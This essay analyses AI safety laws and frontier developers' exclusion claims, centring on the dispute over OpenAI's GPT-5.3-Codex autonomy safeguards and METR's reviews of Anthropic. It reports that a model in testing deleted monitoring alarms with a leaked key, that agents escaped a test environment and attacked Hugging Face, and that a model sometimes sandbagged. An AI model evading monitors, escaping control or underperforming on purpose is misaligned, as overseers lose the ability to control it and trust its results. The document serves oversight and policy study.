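So whether a company breaks the law by skipping a test depends on the exemptions in its own framework. Suppose Fenwick and a competitor are both large frontier developers. Fenwick promises to test every model it releases for biological risk, while the competitor promises to test only those that are "significantly more capable" than its last one. Both then release a small model without testing it. Fenwick has broken the law and the competitor probably hasn't, even if the two models are equally dangerous.

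The law thus gives Fenwick a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely. It can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. A vague exemption makes a violation harder to prove, because the state would have to show that the company misapplied words such as "significantly". The next section examines a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. That allegation also depends on how to read one sentence of a framework.

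A second rule in SB 53 applies whatever the framework says. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Fenwick could break this rule by reporting that it had tested Heron and found a capability absent when it had run no test. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest mistake based on decent evidence would be safe.

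Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The safeguards in the earlier example cost $20 million, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to risk a single fine. However, a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules could damage the company more than the fine.

### New York's amended law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so Fenwick could have broken the law even if it had fully followed its own framework.

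Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, so the wording of exemptions will matter in New York too. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, which could give New York more expertise to question an exclusion.

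### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to show how it meets these laws. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU's Code. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own purposes, including practices that go beyond the law. A promise that appears only there may therefore be harder for California to enforce, although the ban on misleading statements still applies to what OpenAI says about it.

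OpenAI's new framework has some good rules on evidence. The company treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it adds safety margins. It also says that, "out of an abundance of caution", it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. But it presents this as an example of past practice and does not clearly promise to do it every time, so a law that enforces written commitments might not require it to.

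OpenAI also uses the Code's exemptions, but slightly changes the wording of one. The Code lets a provider skip a six-monthly report update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. OpenAI says it will not consider an update necessary if capabilities have not *materially* changed, which leaves it more room for judgment.

OpenAI's treatment of harmful manipulation is harder to reconcile with the Code. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. OpenAI's public document has none for manipulation. The full version sent to the AI Office may contain them, but the public can't tell. The public document does have tiers for loss of control, though OpenAI warns that most of them may change substantially.

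### Three older rules for "not applicable"

Other industries have long had to explain why a requirement doesn't apply to them. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security, lists 93 controls. A company that wants a certificate must write a Statement of Applicability explaining why it included the controls it needs and why it left out any on the list. For example, a company that writes no software could exclude the controls on secure programming. An outside auditor reviews the statement.

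OpenAI holds an ISO 27001 certificate, so it already works under such a rule for security. A similar statement for dangerous capabilities would list every hazard and safeguard and give a reason for each exclusion. The standard also lets a company decide which parts of its business the certificate covers, a weakness that AI developers could copy.

The EU's medical device regulation has 23 general requirements for safety and performance. The manufacturer must identify which ones apply to its device and explain why the others do not. For each one that applies, it must say how it showed that the device complies and name the exact documents that contain the evidence. Independent bodies check this documentation for most devices above low risk.

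Many of these exclusions are easy to verify. If the maker of a surgical clamp says that the rules on software don't apply, an inspector can see that the clamp contains no software. But nobody can tell from inspecting Heron's weights that it lacks knowledge of virology. A written reason would still be useful because it would show whether Fenwick had tested Heron Mini or just assumed the result, but a reviewer would need test data to judge that reason.

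### What chemical companies did with waivers

The closest comparison is REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and larger quantities require more tests. The company may leave out a test if it gives a reason the law allows.

Several of these reasons resemble exclusion claims about AI. A company can predict a substance's effects from tests on a similar one, as Fenwick infers Heron Mini's abilities from Heron's. It can sometimes skip a test because people will have almost no contact with the substance, which is like exempting a model that only a few trusted testers can use. It can also skip certain irritation tests on a strong acid because strong acids are already known to cause burns. OpenAI similarly added biology safeguards to ChatGPT agent without waiting for proof that the model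 needed them.

Official checks found that many of the files were inadequate. In 2018, the European Chemicals Agency examined 286 registrations and found important safety information missing from 211 of them, or 74%. In 2015, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that, of about 1,900 files it had screened on chemicals made or imported in the largest quantities, 58% failed at least one of the requirements it checked. It could not quickly judge many other cases, because the company had used a waiver or an alternative to the standard test and someone would have to examine the reasoning in detail.

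These figures describe whole files, so they don't give a failure rate for waivers alone. The European agency also tended to pick files it suspected had gaps, so 74% is too high as an estimate for all registrations. A missing test also doesn't mean the chemical is dangerous. Even so, the results suggest that companies often give poor reasons when they expect little scrutiny. The EU responded in 2020 by raising the minimum share of files the agency must check from 5% to 20%.

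There are far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical companies, and each of their releases gets much more attention, so it would be wrong to conclude that most of their exclusion claims are false too. But the chemicals agency can check claims more easily than anyone reviewing an AI developer's, because it has a legal list of required tests, which makes gaps easy to spot, and many of those tests follow standard methods. AI developers choose most of their own tests, so a reviewer may have to argue about whether a test was necessary before asking why it is missing.

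The chemicals agency also has more time. A substance registered in 2010 has the same properties today, so an audit many years later can still correct the file. An auditor who took that long to open Fenwick's report might find that Heron was obsolete, or that its weights were on thousands of private computers.

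## The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High for cybersecurity. At that level, the company's framework requires tighter security against theft, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and misalignment safeguards, which protect against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI put the first two in place but decided that the misalignment safeguards did not apply.

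OpenAI argued in the system card that a model rated High for cybersecurity needs misalignment safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long operation without a person directing it. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. It added that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards even for models without long-range autonomy.

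The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by breaking its own rules. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The state attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

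The dispute is partly about what the framework required and partly about what the model could do.

### The wording

OpenAI's framework has a main table with a row for each threshold. One column describes the risk and the next lists the safeguards. Long-range autonomy also appears in a separate table of research topics and in an appendix.

| Part of the framework | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Main table, risk from High cybersecurity models | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability," a model that could get around sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks |
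| Main table, safeguards for those models | Large-scale internal deployment requires misalignment safeguards that meet the High standard |
| Research topics, entry on long-range autonomy | As a "potential response", OpenAI would require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capability for any tracked hazard |
| Appendix on misaligned models | OpenAI can argue that a model is safe because it lacks autonomous capability, with long-range autonomy tests as evidence |

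Sandboxing means running a model in an isolated environment so that it can't affect other systems. A safeguards report is an internal document in which OpenAI describes how a model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.

The condition about autonomy is in the description of the risk. The list of safeguards has no such condition.

### The case for OpenAI's reading

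OpenAI calls the entries in the safeguards column "risk-specific", and its procedure for choosing safeguards starts by identifying the plausible ways a risk could arise in a given deployment. If a model could subvert OpenAI's controls only by acting alone for a long time, and it can't do that, the safeguards have nothing to prevent.

The biology row supports this reading. A model that is High for biology needs security controls and misuse safeguards, but the main table lists no misalignment safeguards for it. Cybersecurity seems to be different because a model skilled at hacking could break out of a sandbox or disable a monitor. The only sentence about that danger in the cybersecurity row begins with the condition about long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could reasonably have meant the condition to cover the misalignment safeguards too.

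The entry in the research table also seems to have an unstated condition. Taken literally, it would require a misalignment report for every model that is High for biology, even one that could only answer questions. OpenAI more likely meant to require the report only if a High model also had long-range autonomy, since that is the subject of the entry.

### The case for the critics' reading

OpenAI wrote other conditions into the safeguards column, which requires misuse safeguards "for external deployment" and misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment." If OpenAI had also meant to make long-range autonomy a condition, it could have added it there. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

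OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguard in the main table mostly redundant if the research table already calls for a misalignment report under the same condition, that a High model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI could answer that the research table lists only potential responses, while the main table requires one of them.

The appendix is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's position. It treats a lack of autonomy as one of several claims that can show a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. Others are that the model's values are sound and that people and other AI systems oversee it reliably. OpenAI may need only one of these claims, if it covers every plausible route to harm. So the requirement would still apply to a model that lacks autonomy, but OpenAI could meet it by proving that the model lacks autonomy. The suggested proof is a set of tests that "show the model cannot act autonomously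 as described in the threat model." OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, so it may not bind the company to that method, but it does indicate what kind of evidence OpenAI had in mind.

Suppose the label on a cleaning product warns that it gives off poisonous gas in conjunction with bleach, and advises wearing a respirator. Someone who knows there is no bleach in the bucket can sensibly leave the respirator off, but anyone who can't tell what is in the bucket should wear it, whichever part of the label mentions bleach.

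The critics' reading fits the text better, mainly because of the appendix. But if OpenAI could have shown that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, it would have had a good answer under either reading. It would have put that evidence in a safeguards report under the critics' reading, and would not have needed a report under OpenAI's reading. Much therefore depends on how good the evidence was.

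### Signs that the model could work alone

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a severe threat such as a cyberattack. The model must also be able to trick people if the attack requires it.

Several results in the system card suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex was at least moving toward long-range autonomy. OpenAI tested it on 15 scenarios, each set in a simulated network and requiring many steps to reach a goal. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 (80%), while GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight (53%). OpenAI wrote that the newer model's progress in these scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency."

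In one scenario, the model had to control a machine through unreliable communication channels, which took patient trial and error. It was the first model OpenAI had seen do this reliably. In another, it found a modified program on an internal server, worked out how the program functioned and used a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had done this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

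The 80% overstates how reliable the model was. OpenAI gave it 16 attempts at each scenario and counted a single success as a pass. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would still pass a scenario about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). The networks were also easier than real ones, with fewer distractions and no defenders to interrupt an attack.

One incident during these tests is directly relevant to the risk in OpenAI's framework. In a scenario about avoiding detection, the model set off too many alarms to be allowed to finish. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that stored the alarms, deleted them and completed the task. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake. After the company fixed this, the model kept trying similar methods without success. The incident showed some of the skill needed to interfere with OpenAI's own monitoring, but it doesn't show that the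 model would do so, because it was playing an attacker.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model with its own security experts and found that the model kept making meaningful progress on difficult tasks after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis. The model could work for so long because of compaction, in which it condenses the record of its earlier work to make room for more. The result is good evidence that the model can work for a long time, but weaker evidence that it can do so autonomously, because OpenAI does not explain how much the experts guided it.

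Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex could sabotage AI research. The model scored an average of 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human experts. Apollo noted that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability." The tasks were short and Apollo told the model to do the sabotage, so they did not test whether it could keep up a long operation or hide one from a monitor.

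### Signs that it could not

The best evidence for OpenAI's position comes from Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the tasks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out attacks with many stages. To succeed, a model must choose between branches of a plan, obey constraints and recover from unexpected events. These skills are much closer to long-range autonomy than finding a single flaw is.

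OpenAI did not publish the number of challenges or attempts, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence from zero successes is. If Irregular made only ten independent attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. With 100 attempts, the upper bound would be about 3%.

On Irregular's other challenges, the model was not consistently better than its predecessors. It succeeded in 72% of attempts at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the two were about equally good at avoiding detection. When it stopped early, it had often given up or asked for hints, against instructions, and Irregular had to restart it. A model that often needs restarting isn't very autonomous, although a user could write a simple program to restart it.

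OpenAI's three main cybersecurity tests, as the company describes them, also do not involve tricking people. A model could pass all of them and still fall short of the framework's definition of long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's experts had also seen more than outsiders, and they agreed that the model lacked the capability. Their judgment deserves some weight, but OpenAI published neither their reasoning nor any disagreement among them. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. This makes it somewhat less likely that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks autonomy, but a model that tops a benchmark may still be unable to run a cyberattack for several days.

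On this evidence, GPT-5.3-Codex may well have lacked long-range autonomy as OpenAI defined it. Otherwise, the Irregular result would be hard to explain, unless the test was small or Irregular failed to draw out the model's full ability. But the appendix requires a stronger conclusion than "may well have lacked".

### Doubt counted differently for hacking and autonomy

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had not defined a score at which a model would have it. It relied on proxies such as Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model completes through a computer's command line. The card gives neither the model's Terminal-Bench score nor the score that would have counted as long-range autonomy. Readers therefore can't check the central factual claim against OpenAI's own evidence.

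In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about long-range autonomy. It had no definitive proof that the model was High for cybersecurity, but it applied safeguards anyway, explaining that it "cannot rule out" that possibility. It left out the safeguards for long-range autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of that capability.

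The two capabilities also overlap. A model can reach the High threshold by automating "end-to-end cyber operations" against reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. A model that can carry out a whole cyberattack automatically seems to have most of what long-range autonomy requires. It might still lack that autonomy if it needed a person to choose the target, solve unexpected problems and restart it. But without a test for long-range autonomy, OpenAI had no good way to tell whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed such help.

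If OpenAI had used the same rule for both capabilities, it would have needed misalignment safeguards good enough to describe in a safeguards report, which it did not have. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but it checked the model's actions only after they happened. OpenAI said this would not prevent harm, or stop the model from subverting other safeguards, well enough for such a report. The monitoring did suggest that the model had little tendency to misbehave, and Apollo found low rates of covert deception. But Apollo also found that the model occasionally sandbagged, which makes every reassuring test score a little less certain.

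OpenAI's compliance therefore depended on the claim that the safeguards did not apply, because it could not argue that it had them anyway.

The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. This criticism seems fair. It is understandable that nobody noticed the problem before GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach this part of the framework, but OpenAI had found it by the time it published the system card and could have amended the framework first. Instead, it explained in the card that it had meant the rule more narrowly, at a time when the broader reading would have required safeguards it did not have.

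### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, connected the attack to an allegation his group made in February. The model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy," he said, "so where are the safeguards now."

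He has a good point about the newer models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Models that can do this seem to meet OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, except perhaps the part about tricking people. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, so even under its own reading of the framework, the models would need misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

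The attack is much weaker evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex. Newer models carried it out five months after that model's release, and an older model could have failed at the first step. Hundreds of agents working together may also achieve something that one agent cannot. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability, so the attack is a poor guide to how they would behave in ordinary use.

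The break-in does undermine part of OpenAI's reasoning in February. The company had described a model escaping its controls as a risk to prepare for "ahead of more capable systems." Within half a year, more capable systems had escaped their controls, leaving little time to prepare. OpenAI's judgment of what its models could do also became harder to trust, because its chief scientist said the company had underestimated the model involved.

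On July 20, OpenAI described an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI said that tests intended for models that work for shorter periods may miss such behavior. The company noticed the problem because it was monitoring the model closely, and it paused access while it improved the tests and safeguards. This is a good argument for monitoring a model before anyone has proved that it can work alone for long, because monitoring may provide the first evidence that it can.

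OpenAI could still check the February claim more directly by putting GPT-5.3-Codex through the same evaluation, in a properly isolated copy of the environment, with the same number of agents and the same tools. If the agents escaped and attacked an outside target, the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy would be very hard to defend. If they repeatedly failed, OpenAI would have better evidence for its claim than it had at release. It does not appear to have published such a test.

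Even under the critics' reading, the framework might not have covered the break-in. The disputed rule applies to "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could argue that the evaluation the agents were taking was not a deployment. OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not cover every run in which a model used tools, so settling the meaning of "in conjunction with" would not have closed this gap.

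### What happened to the clause

OpenAI promised in February to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, based on the model's autonomy and ability to deceive. A model in the second tier can do sustained, complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably avoid detection. OpenAI does not assign specific safeguards to any tier, but it promises to take appropriate measures and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

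The new document omits the disputed clause and does not replace it with a clearer one. Critics of a later model who wanted to bring a complaint like the Midas Project's under the new document would have to argue that OpenAI's measures were not "appropriate", a much vaguer standard than whether a required safeguard was missing. They could still cite the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices.

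When OpenAI announced its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) suggested that the bigger test would be whether the next version made the emergency safeguards permanent. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for its training runs and said that a framework to codify them was unfinished. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December, so the ambiguous wording from April 2025 remains in effect.

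OpenAI has changed its practice more than its text. The wider monitoring rule it adopted in August covers models at least as capable as Sol. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the company's approach to internal deployment as alignment testing and close monitoring.

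The August rule is easier to apply than the February one because OpenAI only has to compare a model with Sol, and nobody has to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy. Weaker models may still fall outside the rule, as GPT-5.3-Codex probably would.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state had begun investigating after the Hugging Face attack. That attack, rather than the Midas Project's allegation, therefore appears to have prompted the case.

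The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but disclosed only 27 incidents to the public.

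No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI's monitoring in July had some of the same weaknesses that OpenAI had acknowledged in February, since the company discovered a serious problem only after the harm was done.

The state brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The caption does not cite SB 53. In the opening paragraphs, the state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies" but does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex or the clause on long-range autonomy. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so such a case could in principle include a breach of SB 53.

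The state may have little reason to take that route. It can prove that OpenAI misled people about its monitoring by comparing what the company said with what it did. A case over GPT-5.3-Codex would require a court to interpret the clause and perhaps to decide whether the model had a capability that OpenAI could not measure well. No public enforcement action over that model appears to have followed the Midas Project's allegation, and no court has decided which reading of the clause is right.

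## How a reviewer can challenge an exclusion

The Midas Project had to argue about GPT-5.3-Codex without seeing the test score that OpenAI relied on. People who doubt an exclusion claim are often in this position, and they may be tempted to argue that the model is dangerous, which is hard to prove from outside. It is usually easier to work out what must be true for the developer's claim to hold, and then ask for evidence. A reviewer can do this in nine steps:

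1. Restate the claim so that evidence could show it to be false.
2. Quote the rule that the developer relies on, with its version and date.
3. List the premises behind the claim.
4. Match each premise to the developer's evidence for it.
5. Look for defeaters, the specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument.
6. Check which version of the model the developer tested, with what settings and how many attempts, and how far the result was from the threshold.
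7. Ask for an independent test, or run one.
8. Look for contrary evidence in public benchmarks and real use.
9. Accept the claim, accept it with conditions, or treat the hazard as applicable.

### A model that is "only for coding"

Suppose Fenwick releases Heron Code, a model for writing software. Its system card reports no biology tests and gives this reason: "Not applicable. Heron Code is only for coding."

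No test result could contradict that sentence, because it describes what Fenwick sells the model for. The reviewer therefore restates it as a claim about what the model can do. Fenwick considers a model dangerous if it scores 65% or higher on the company's biology test, so the claim becomes "Heron Code would score below 65%, even with its refusals removed and a search engine attached."

Next, the reviewer finds the rule that covers the exclusion. Suppose Fenwick promises in its safety framework to run biology tests on every new model unless the model has "no plausible chance" of reaching the threshold. This exception depends on what the model can do, but Fenwick's reason is based on how it wants customers to use the model. A model built for coding can still have extensive knowledge of biology. OpenAI, for example, built GPT-5.3-Codex for coding but still treated it as High for biology.

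Fenwick's conclusion could still be right if these premises are true:

- Heron Code learned little biology in training.
- Its programming skill doesn't make up for this, for example by letting it run software that designs proteins.
- A search engine would not supply the missing knowledge.

The card contains no evidence for any of them, so the reviewer writes to Fenwick. The table shows two replies the company might send.

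| Question | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| How did you make Heron Code? | We trained Heron further on code | We trained it from scratch on code and software manuals |
| How much biology does it know? | We haven't checked | It got 27% on 300 questions with four options each, about the same as guessing |
| Which version did you test? | None | One that does not refuse |
| What if a user adds a search engine? | Our terms of use forbid biology questions | Its score rises to 38% |
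| Can it use protein-design software? | Probably, since it can run most programs | It failed 60 different tasks that an outside biologist chose |
| When will you test again? | We have no plans to | In six months, or sooner if we add tools or training data |
| **Verdict** | **Treat the hazard as applicable** | **Accept with conditions** |

In Reply A, Fenwick gives the reviewer a reason to worry. Further training on code probably left most of Heron's biology knowledge intact, and Heron might be able to score up to 70%. The terms of use are a weak safeguard, and no safeguard can support a claim about what a model is unable to do. The reviewer has shown that Fenwick has no basis for skipping the tests, but not that Heron Code is dangerous.

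Reply B is much better. A score of 38% on 300 questions means the model's true score on similar questions is very unlikely to be above about 44%, which is 21 points below the danger level. The software result is less conclusive, because 60 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.9%. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor measure of how well a model can guide someone through laboratory work. The reviewer could reasonably accept the exclusion on condition that Fenwick publishes these results and keeps the weights private.

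A reviewer might accept the claim without conditions if Heron Code could only complete a half-written line of code. If Fenwick did not reply, the outcome would depend on who has the burden of proof, and an outsider could say only that the claim was unsupported.

### Finding the right doubts

Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have studied how to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument. *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, sorts defeaters by which part of an argument they cast doubt on.

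A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. If a biologist got Heron Code to fix a mistake in a dangerous laboratory procedure, that would count against Fenwick's claim however good its test was. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt a piece of evidence, for instance that Fenwick tested a version that refused biology questions. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, Heron Code could have scored 38% on written questions and still be useful in a laboratory.

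It helps a developer choose a response if it knows which kind of doubt it faces. Fenwick could address the refusals by rerunning the test on another version of the model, but that would not resolve the doubt about laboratory work.

On this approach, confidence in a claim grows as the developer eliminates reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. The number eliminated can mislead, since Fenwick might answer nine trivial objections and ignore the one that mattered. A reviewer should therefore note how much of the argument depends on each defeater and what evidence would settle it. Each defeater should also be specific enough to investigate, such as "the model's score fell when you labelled the questions as a safety test". "The model may be hiding something" is too general because it applies to every model.

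Public benchmarks and users' reports are a good source of rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false. If Heron Code did well on a public biology benchmark, Fenwick would have to explain why its own result differed so much. The training data might have contained the benchmark's answers, or outsiders might have used a better prompt.

### When an acceptance expires

An exclusion that was sound in March can be wrong by September, so every acceptance needs an expiry date. Six months seems a sensible maximum, since Anthropic already reassesses its models' risks every three to six months. The reviewer should also list events that reopen the question sooner:

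- The developer trains the model further, gives it new tools or releases its weights.
- Someone finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities.
- The developer changes the rule, or withdraws a result that the claim relied on.
- A user or an outside tester gets the model to do something that the developer had ruled out.

A date is also necessary because a developer may not notice one of these events. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then revised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If a reviewer had excused Anthropic from another safeguard because those classifiers were in place, that decision should also have been reconsidered when the gap was discovered.

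### Missing explanations in company reports

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually published evaluation scores without explaining why those scores indicated safety.

OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported. OpenAI concluded that the model was still below its High threshold, but did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what result would have changed it. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area. It shared results from six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores. In both cases, a reviewer would have a claim and some evidence, but no explanation of how the evidence supports the claim.

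Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for an older Claude model on a set of AI research tasks, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind raised its model's score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

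Comparing a developer's reports over time can also reveal reasons to doubt an exclusion. Anthropic wrote in its Claude 3.7 Sonnet report that one biology test had become too easy to be used to rule out a capability. AI Lab Watch notes that Anthropic later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on this test, without mentioning its earlier warning.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they can't show how common such problems are. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's reasoning was wrong, but Stein-Perlman thinks the model still lacked dangerous capabilities.

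He wants companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he says should be easy. Similarly, under STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developers should report what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. A developer that concludes the risk is low should also describe the results that would have changed its conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the standard and recommended more openness where reporting was still limited. A developer could meet every part of STREAM and still have chosen a poor test, but readers would find it easier to tell.

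### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has been able to check Anthropic's claims more thoroughly than outsiders can, because Anthropic let it see unpublished evidence. METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. It describes the material METR saw, including the unredacted report and a critique by one of Anthropic's teams.

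METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that the company had not trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken a relevant ability. Another item concerned whether Anthropic had rewarded or penalized the content of the model's written reasoning. A model trained this way may learn to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, and people who monitor the reasoning will then miss them. Anthropic first answered that it had done a negligible amount of this training. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

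That exchange supports asking follow-up questions, since a reviewer who had stopped at the checklist would have recorded a false reassurance. METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had spoken to only one by the time it finished. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute. METR agreed that the risk was very low, and its list of issues shrank from 23 in an earlier draft to 12.

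A later review addressed a claim closer to an ordinary exclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, so the risk from automated research was very low. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey.

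The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it would use the results to rule the next risk level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see."

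According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the employees, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

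METR also raised an undercutting defeater. Even if the model could not replace researchers completely, it might speed up their work enough to be dangerous. For example, AI systems could run all the experiments while people chose the direction of the research.

METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the company's conclusion. METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. That was a sensible way to judge the claim in May, but this record of public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February.

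METR also examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have acquired dangerous goals because its training and capabilities were similar enough to Opus 4.5's. After seeing private details of the changes between the two models, METR thought the changes might be too large for Opus 4.5's good behavior to provide much assurance about Opus 4.6. METR then reworded this point to reveal less about the changes, so outsiders can't judge how large they were.

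### A claim just below the threshold

The same issue came up again in August, over one of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research, a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

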